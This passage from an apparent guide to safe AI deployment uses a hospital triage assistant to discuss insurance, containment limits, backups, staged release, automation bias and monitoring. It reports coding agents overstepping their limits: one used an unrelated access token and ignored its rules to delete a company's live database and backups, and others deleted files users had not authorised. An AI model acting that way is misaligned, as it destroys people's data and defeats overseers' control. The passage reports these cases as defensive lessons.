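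These frameworks and reports cover catastrophes, so the hospital group could learn almost nothing from them about missed heart attacks. Even a vendor with an excellent framework would have to provide separate evidence about those.

### What a vendor's contract covers

Some risk remains after the board approves the assistant, and the group can arrange for someone else to pay for part of any losses. It might first ask the vendor for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the group's losses from certain kinds of claim. AI vendors often offer one for claims that their product infringed a copyright, but they are much less willing to cover injuries, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees.

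Suppose the hospital group pays $200,000 a year for the assistant, and a patient has a stroke while their message sits in the routine queue, then wins $3 million in damages. Even if the vendor is entirely to blame, the cap leaves the group to pay $2.8 million. A higher cap helps only if the vendor can pay. A faulty update would reach all 200 of its customers at once, and if each claimed $200,000, the vendor would owe $40 million. That would probably bankrupt a small company, so its indemnity would be least reliable after a widespread failure, when hospitals most need it.

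Other contract terms can prevent injuries as well as pay for them. The group could ask for notice before every update, the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, access to the assistant's records, and prompt warnings when another customer finds a fault. A hospital with limited bargaining power should probably negotiate for these before it argues about the cap.

### Insurance for AI losses

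Until recently, many companies could assume their ordinary insurance covered losses from AI, because nothing in the policies excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it with computer attacks 20 years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses from standard policies and began selling separate cyber insurance.

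The same change is now under way for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a US company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. By September it was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies, and that most policyholders have not checked theirs. This matters to hospitals because professional liability policies usually cover claims over patient care.

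Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that this could leave claims in dispute. Clear exclusions for AI may cause disputes too. If the assistant marks a stroke as routine, and a nurse skims the message and misses the stroke, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the hospital could argue that it arose out of the nurse's mistake. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

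A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did at the start. Such a policy would suit a hospital whose assistant got worse after an update. It might pay nothing if the assistant had missed 2% of emergencies from the first day, because its performance would not have dropped.

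### Why AI losses are hard to price

Lyons says insurers are cautious because they have little loss history and because AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. For example, one badly adjusted inspection system on a production line could pass an entire run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals, each with a 5% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and between 4 and 16 in most years. It can charge each hospital $50,000 plus a margin and keep enough in reserve for a bad year.

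If all 200 hospitals use the same vendor, and claims arise only from a faulty update that hits every customer, each hospital's chance of a claim is still 5% a year and the average total loss is still $10 million a year. But all 200 hospitals claim in the same year, once every 20 years on average, for a total of $200 million. The insurer has to hold far more money in reserve to sell the same cover, or it may decline to sell it.

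The insurer also has no good way to know that the chance is 5%. If five years pass without such an update, the annual chance could still be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. The fair premium for each hospital could then be anything from almost nothing to $450,000. Waiting for more data helps less than it would with house fires, because the vendor will replace the model several times during the wait.

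### What insurance does for the person hurt

Risk transfer does not itself reduce harm to the patient, so Ziosi and colleagues leave it out of their survey's section on mitigation. Insurance can help an injured patient by making sure there is money to pay for years of care, but it pays only if the patient makes a claim. A woman who never learns that her message sat unread overnight will probably put her stroke down to bad luck and make no claim. She and her family then bear the whole loss, and it never appears in the insurer's figures.

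Insurance can also weaken a hospital's incentive to prevent harm. A safeguard that prevents a $1 million claim every ten years saves an uninsured hospital $100,000 a year on average. An insured hospital saves only what the insurer takes off its premium, which may be nothing if the insurer cannot tell which safeguards work. The board should therefore decide how many delayed patients it will tolerate before it looks at an insurance quote.

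## Limiting the damage from failures nobody foresaw

Insurance pays only after someone suffers a loss. FMEA and STPA can help prevent losses, but only from failures the team thinks of. A deployer can guard against other failures by limiting what the system can do, whatever goes wrong with it.

The damage from a fault depends on how much harm each wrong action does, how many such actions the system takes before someone stops it, and how much of the harm staff cannot undo. A deployer can limit all three without knowing what will cause the fault, though every such limit has a drawback when the system is working well. For example, the $5,000 daily limit on the hospital group's refund agent caps each day's loss from any fault, but it will also delay some legitimate refunds on busy days.

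### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to run their bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When its login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

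The agent needed an access token for that, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed almost any action on the account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume.

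On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the data, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, although it kept separate disaster backups at another site. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had restored everything within 30 minutes of stepping in (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News).

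Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that customers could not easily see which to choose. These tokens restrict a program to one project or environment. A token for the staging environment alone would have stopped this deletion, but one for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database.

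The agent's standing written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

A delay before deletion would have let Crane cancel it that afternoon. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. Railway has since added the delay there, and now delays the deletion of backups too. PocketOS could not have added the delay itself, but it could have saved a copy of its database with another company every night, which would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and points to separate exports as the protection.

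### Limits on uses, access and speed

Makers of driverless cars define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. When conditions fall outside it, the car has to hand over to a driver or stop safely.

The hospital group could define similar conditions for its message assistant. The assistant might sort only typed messages in English from adults writing about themselves, while everything else goes straight to a nurse. That would protect Polish speakers and patients who send photos, even if nobody had yet shown that the assistant handles their messages badly. If 15% of messages fell outside the conditions, nurses would sort 15,000 a month by hand, which would take 250 hours at a minute each.

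The deployment also needs a way to detect cases outside the conditions. A simple program can detect a photo or a foreign language, but it may miss that a mother is writing about her baby, so the form would need a question about who the message concerns. Stopping can also be unsafe. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped when their software was uncertain, and some blocked emergency vehicles.

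Computer-security specialists recommend least access, which means giving each person or program only the records and powers its task requires. If the assistant can open only the sender's own record, a message with hidden instructions cannot make it leak anyone else's. But an assistant with no access to records would not know that a man complaining of indigestion had a heart attack last year. Narrow permissions also take time to set up, and staff in a hurry tend to create one broad permission that works for everything.

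Limits on speed and spending give people time to react. US stock exchanges adopted a version called a circuit breaker after share prices fell by more than 20% in one day in October 1987. Whatever the cause, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day.

A hospital could do the same with a simple counter. If the assistant usually puts 40 messages a day in the urgent queue and one day puts in fewer than 20, the counter would send all new messages to nurses until someone found out why. This would catch an update that made the assistant mark everything as routine, but not a few heart attacks that the assistant mistook for indigestion. It might also stop the assistant needlessly on a quiet public holiday.

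Circuit breakers can also change the behaviour they are meant to control. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators then suspended it.

Many companies limit how many steps an AI agent can take alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Without such a limit, a person would often notice trouble too late. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. But a limit on the number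 of steps would not have protected PocketOS, because one command did all the damage, so companies also have to limit what an agent can change.

### Undoing actions and keeping separate backups

Some actions are easy to make reversible. If the hospital's assistant cancels duplicate appointments, the booking system can hold each cancellation for 24 hours and tell the patient, who can reply if both appointments were real. Nobody else can book the slot during that time. A few actions can't be undone, such as emailing a medical record to the wrong person. The group should either prevent the assistant from taking those actions or have a person approve each one.

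A backup can undo a deletion only if the deletion does not erase the backup too. On 4 November 2026, an agent running Claude erased a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross reports that the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that the agent could not reach. A television production reportedly lost a finished season weeks before release when an agent with access to its server wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

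A backup with the same supplier can be lost too, even when no AI is involved. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets. Google's copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but the fund also had a backup with a different company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024). According to the same newsletter, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline in May 2026 by blocking its account, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion.

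The hospital would pay for the extra storage, and its patients' messages can leak from the backup as well as from the original. Staff also have to practise restoring from the backup. Otherwise, they may discover during an emergency that it is incomplete or that nobody remembers the password.

### A manual fallback

If the assistant stops, nurses can read messages in the order they arrive. The group receives about 3,300 a day, so at a minute each, seven nurses working eight-hour shifts can read them all. The group has enough staff for this as long as it follows the safety case and has nurses read every message the same day.

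If the assistant works well and a manager later cuts the team to two nurses, they could read only 960 messages a day, and a failure would leave another 2,340 unread every day it lasted. A credible fallback therefore uses up some of the savings that made the assistant attractive. The group could reduce the cost by training nurses from other departments to help, and by posting a notice on the message page asking patients to phone about anything urgent when the assistant is down.

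People may also lose skills that they stop using. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, includes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before their clinics began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because a single before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes.

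The group can keep its fallback usable by testing it. If it switches the assistant off for one afternoon every three months, nurses practice sorting without it, and the group learns how quickly the backlog grows. It should choose an ordinary weekday and add staff for the first test, since patients will be waiting during it.

### Staged release

With a staged release, a deployer gives a system a small share of the work and increases the share only if the results are good. The hospital group might start with 5% of its messages, which would be 5,000 a month, 50 of them urgent.

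Suppose live messages are harder than the 3,000 in the test, and the assistant misses 1% of urgent ones instead of at most 0.1%. That would still be good by the standards of published tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI triage tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. The studies defined such errors differently, and none reported serious harm from them.

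The chance that the assistant sorts all 50 urgent messages correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The group therefore has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one miss in the first month. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| Share of messages | Urgent messages a month | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 25% | 250 | 2.5 | 92% |
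| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A small trial protects patients, but the group learns little from it. If the first month passes without a miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the miss rate, which would mean up to 60 misses a month after a full launch. The group would need about 300 urgent messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss at the true rate of 1%. Collecting them would take six months at 5% of full volume, and the vendor may well replace the model in that time.

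A staged release is much better at catching large faults. Suppose an update made the assistant treat every message with a photo as routine. If a third of urgent messages had photos, the assistant would send about 17 of the trial's 50 urgent messages to the routine queue, compared with over 300 after a full launch. A nurse could find those 17 by rereading the trial's whole routine queue, which would take about 83 hours a month.

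The group also has to choose which 5% to include. A single clinic is easy to train and easy to switch back, but it may have no Polish-speaking patients. A random sample from all the clinics would be more representative, but every nurse would have to follow both the old process and the new one.

Moving slowly can also harm patients. Nurses working alone miss about five of the 1,000 urgent messages that arrive each month. If the assistant's true miss rate were 0.1%, it would miss one, so almost four patients would wait unnecessarily each month the trial was limited to 5% of messages. The group can learn faster by first running the assistant in the background while nurses sort every message themselves, which would test it on all 1,000 urgent messages each month. The 5% trial can then focus on how nurses work once they can see the assistant's answers.

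### Human review

At full scale and a 1% miss rate, the assistant puts ten urgent messages a month in the routine queue. Nurses who catch 80% of them leave two patients waiting. If habit lowers their catch rate to 40%, they leave six, which triples the number of patients in danger even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The habit could form easily, because a nurse reading 480 routine messages a day would see an emergency only about once a month.

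Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Corrections take extra effort for the nurses too, because leaving a message in the routine queue takes none, while moving it means opening the record and perhaps phoning the patient.

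In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

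In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing both to accept a source and to change their minds. Still, the hospital group should be wary of an assistant that gives persuasive reasons for its sorting, because "Routine: mild indigestion after a meal" might reassure a nurse more than "routine" alone.

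Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The half whose advice had errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the half whose advice had no planted errors. No group worked without advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

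Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong advice from an AI system overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a wrong answer.

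Reviewers do much better when a failure is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed defects that made an automatic check fail but often missed those that passed the checks. They were often highly confident even when they missed a defect. An emergency in the routine queue is the kind of defect they often missed, because it has already passed the only check.

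Extra cues can help physicians who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, half saw ChatGPT's advice along with a reminder of its general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. If a case misled all the models, a green light would make physicians more likely to accept the wrong advice.

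Another approach comes from airports, where X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a false image of a weapon in a real bag to keep them used to finding weapons. Adding ten invented emergencies a month would double the number the hospital's nurses see, though it would waste some time.

These experiments were mostly short, so they cannot be used to tell how far a nurse's attention falls over a year. The hospital group should treat 80% as a starting figure and measure it again. Before comparing prices, it should also ask how much review each product needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so the first would need about a third more review.

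### Defence in depth

None of these measures is reliable enough alone. Nuclear engineers use several barriers in succession, an approach they call defence in depth, and design each barrier assuming that the one before it has failed. In a typical reactor, the fuel is sealed in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which is itself inside a containment building. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

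The hospital's layers of protection might start with rules that send photos and foreign-language messages straight to nurses. The assistant sorts the rest, nurses read the routine queue the same day, and an automatic reply tells every patient which symptoms need an ambulance. If the assistant puts ten emergencies in the routine queue, nurses might find eight, and one of the other two patients might call an ambulance after reading the automatic reply. One patient would then be left waiting. More could be left waiting if the layers fail for the same reason, such as when a nurse and the assistant both mistake a heart attack for indigestion.

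PocketOS also had several layers of protection: written rules for the agent, a staging environment separate from the live system, and backups. The token made the separation useless, and the backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Someone reviewing the safeguards beforehand could have asked of each one what protection would remain if it failed.

### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

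Perrow's warning about added safety devices applies here, because each new layer is another thing that can break, and staff may understand the whole system less well with every addition. In 1966, part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from plates that the designers had added late in the project for safety. Waymo's confirmation requests caused similar trouble during the power cut.

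Layers of safeguards can also make people careless. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. A nurse may skim the routine queue because she knows patients receive an automatic warning, while the manager who wrote the warning is counting on the nurse to catch problems. A board that sees five safeguards on a diagram may approve a more dangerous use, and so lose the safety they added.

This objection is strong against safeguards that add parts to the system, such as a second model that checks the first or a remote worker who has to approve each step, but much weaker against safeguards that take away some of the AI's powers. An agent that cannot delete files has fewer ways to interact with the rest of the system than one that can, and a $5,000 cap on refunds is easier to understand than a program that looks for suspicious ones. The hospital group should therefore remove the powers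 the assistant does not need before it adds safeguards to supervise the rest.

Some added layers are still worth having. The Three Mile Island accident would have been far worse without a containment building. The group can limit the false confidence that layers create by making each one fail on purpose. It might switch off the automatic reply for a day, or have a nurse leave 20 invented emergencies in the routine queue to see whether anyone else finds them. If nobody does, the group should take the layer that should have caught them off the diagram until it works.

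## Monitoring systems in use, learning from incidents and controlling changes

Tests before launch cannot cover what the vendor, patients and nurses will change afterwards, so the hospital group has to keep measuring.

### What to measure

Changes in the incoming messages are the earliest signs of trouble. Staff can count how many messages arrive each day and how many contain photos or a language other than English. If dictated messages rise from 2% of the total to 10% in a month, the assistant is handling many cases unlike those in its tests. That is a reason to test it again, even though it may be sorting these messages well.

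The assistant's outputs are just as easy to count, but the totals reveal only large faults. If the assistant missed four more emergencies in a month, the urgent queue would receive 1,196 messages instead of 1,200, a drop too small to notice.

An override, where a nurse moves a message to the other queue, is better evidence because a person has read the message and disagreed. But the number of overrides can fall because the assistant has improved or because the nurses have stopped reading carefully. The group can tell which by checking whether the nurses still find invented emergencies. Complaints are rarer, but patients may report problems that nobody thought to count, such as a form that rejects their photos.

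Outcomes matter most, because the group uses the assistant to get sick patients treated in time, but they are also the last evidence to arrive. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the assistant misplaces one urgent message a month. If nurses find 80% of those in time and one in ten of the remaining patients suffers lasting harm, the group will see one such injury about every 50 months. If the miss rate rose to 0.5%, it would see one about every ten months, so it could wait most of a year for the first injury and still not know whether the assistant had got worse.

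Few makers of medical AI measure patient outcomes. One review is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

Another review, *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, recommends that hospitals decide before launch how often to take each measurement, who is responsible for it, and what result will trigger an investigation, a return to the old version or a permanent shutdown.

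### Detecting a fivefold rise in misses

Suppose a vendor update raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the assistant misplaces five urgent messages a month instead of one. The group might look for the change by having a clinician read 500 of the month's 99,000 or so routine messages, which takes about eight hours. Each misplaced emergency has a 500 in 99,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the five is

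1 − (1 − 500/99,000)⁵ ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%. At that rate, the audit would take 40 months on average to find its first miss. For a 95% chance of finding one within a month, the clinician would have to read about 45,000 messages, which would take around 740 hours.

The group could instead rerun 1,000 past messages that it knows to be urgent. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. This works much better because every message in the set is an emergency the assistant could miss, while only about one in 20,000 messages in the routine queue is a missed emergency.

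Even without an update, an assistant that misses 0.1% of urgent messages has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 1,000 it has not sorted before, so a miss in the rerun does not prove that the assistant has got worse. The group therefore needs the old version's answers to the same messages, so that it can look for emergencies that the old version caught and the new one missed. Because answers can vary from run to run, staff should run any such message several times on both versions.

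The test set does not measure how the assistant handles kinds of message it doesn't contain. Random audits help find common faults that nobody expected. If the assistant began to misread 1% of routine messages, perhaps by confusing two similar drug names, a random sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one example.

Nurses' overrides can provide a third check. If nurses find 80% of misplaced emergencies, the update would raise the number they move to the urgent queue from about one a month to four. An alarm set at four a month would go off by mistake in about one month in 100 and have a 57% chance of detecting the update in its first month.

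The group can also start with patients' outcomes and trace them back to their messages. It might find that 300 patients a month visit an emergency department within three days of sending a message that the assistant marked as routine. A nurse could read those messages in five hours and would be far more likely to find missed emergencies in them than in a random sample. However, the emergency department records might arrive weeks late and would leave out patients who went to another group's hospital.

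### Responding to an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In this example, the vendor updates the model without notice. Nine days later, a routine rerun of the test set shows that the new version misses six emergencies that the old one caught.

The staff member who sees the result should stop the assistant or return it to the old version without waiting to learn the cause. Restoring the old version may erase the version number, the settings and the logs, so IT staff should save them first if they can do so within minutes.

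The group then has to find and tell the people affected. Nearly 30,000 messages have arrived since the update, and reading them all would take about 500 hours. A quicker way is to run the old version on them and start with the messages it marks as urgent but the new version marked as routine. If there are 150, a nurse can read them in two and a half hours and phone anyone who may still be in danger. Patients whose treatment was late should also be told what happened, even if they have recovered. The vendor needs to know the same day, because its other customers may have the same fault.

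The investigation should then explain both what was wrong with the model and how the fault reached patients. Here, the investigators would ask why the vendor could change the model without the hospital's approval and why nine days passed before anyone ran the test. If they conclude only that a nurse overlooked a message, the next update could cause the same problem.

To correct the problem, the group might block untested updates and add the missed messages to its test set. The head nurse and the safety team can then agree to restart the assistant. The last step is a full report to regulators, the insurer and other hospitals. Some legal deadlines run from the day an organisation learns of an incident, so it may have to send a short notice long before the investigation ends.

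### What pilots and doctors report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

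Drug regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects, so a doctor who sees liver failure in a patient on a new drug can report it without proving that the drug caused it. US manufacturers must report within 15 days any serious side effect that is not on the drug's label. But *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, found that reporting systems typically missed 94% of side effects.

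Regulators can still learn from the reports they do get. If liver failure appears in 2% of the reports about one drug but 0.4% of the reports about all other drugs, they have a reason to investigate. They can make this comparison without knowing how many people took the drug, but they cannot use it to work out how often the drug causes liver failure.

AI has nothing quite like aviation's system for reporting errors or the system for comparing drugs. A hospital using an AI assistant could copy the aviation rule by letting nurses report errors to someone other than their manager. To copy the comparison between drugs, hospitals would all have to record the product, version and type of failure in the same way.

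### AI incident databases and legal duties

The best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, depend heavily on news coverage and voluntary submissions. They are useful for finding hazards but are likely to omit events that rarely make the news, such as a nurse's near miss with an appointment message.

The counts in incident databases are not rates, because a rate also requires a measure of how much people used the systems. The incidents that Tang and colleagues collected from AIAAIC include 346 from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. If people used AI ten times as much in the second period, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by more than half. The count may also have risen because journalists paid more attention or the database's editors searched harder. Waymo's crash count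 could be converted to a rate only because the company also reported the miles its cars drove.

Severity scores in these databases can also be unreliable. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a study showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. The paper suggests ranking harms instead of giving them exact scores. A ranking avoids false precision, but it still leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

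Legal reporting duties cover only some incidents. US manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the regulator about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and deployers must inform the provider immediately. These duties will have little effect until the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law is aimed at catastrophic risks.

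The hospital's assistant could fall outside all of these rules. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised any device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive also reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A regulator might then learn of a missed heart attack only through a report made under general patient-safety rules, and that report might not mention AI.

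### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give some evidence of how often medical AI goes wrong after release. In the United States, a recall can mean a repair or a software correction as well as removing a product from use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

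Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later used slightly different data in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), with a median time to recall of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. This difference may have other causes, since the estimates were too uncertain to show that a missing study raised the risk once Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices. Lee and colleagues did find a clear association between recalls and a lack of clinical validation.

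A recall also does not show that the AI was at fault. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software, so faulty equipment may explain many of the recalls. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common problem reported was how people used them, which affected 12.

Reports of problems gave incomplete warning. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in the FDA's database of device problems or safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

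Incident records may never show a slow loss of accuracy. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, points out that nobody has to report gradual decline to the FDA. *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), by Sharon Davis and colleagues, measured this kind of decline in seven models built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on the next nine years of patients. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital with a fixed alert cut-off would have flagged more and more patients who did not need attention.

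Updating a model can correct such errors but also introduce new ones. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence*, another study of recalls, found that software changes contributed substantially to the recalls.

### Changes approved in advance

US medical device manufacturers usually need new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining of an AI model required this, many manufacturers would leave old models in place. The FDA therefore lets them get approval for a set of future changes when it first authorises a device, through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes these plans, and the FDA reissued it under the same title in 2025.

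The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and inform users, and specifies the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan.

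In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan for changes allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the new version still detects nearly as many real cases as the original. The retrained model turns out to also predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application because the plan included no tests for it. In another example, the manufacturer can extend software that examines photographs of skin to new smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard, but not to heat-sensing cameras or to use by patients.

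The guidance calls for comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed across updates. A version that fails must not go into use, but the manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible when a file was corrupt, but allowing it also gives manufacturers an incentive to blame failures on unrelated causes.

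The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (how well it recognised people with the disease) and specificity (how well it recognised people without it), and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

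Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). About a quarter of the public summaries of those plans did not explain how users would learn of a change. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few manufacturers had adopted plans.

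### Updates to a language model

A change control plan suits software with one narrow task better than it suits a language model. A manufacturer can plan to add a new X-ray machine and test the result, but when a vendor replaces a language model, every answer may change in ways nobody can list beforehand. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that these plans cover only changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

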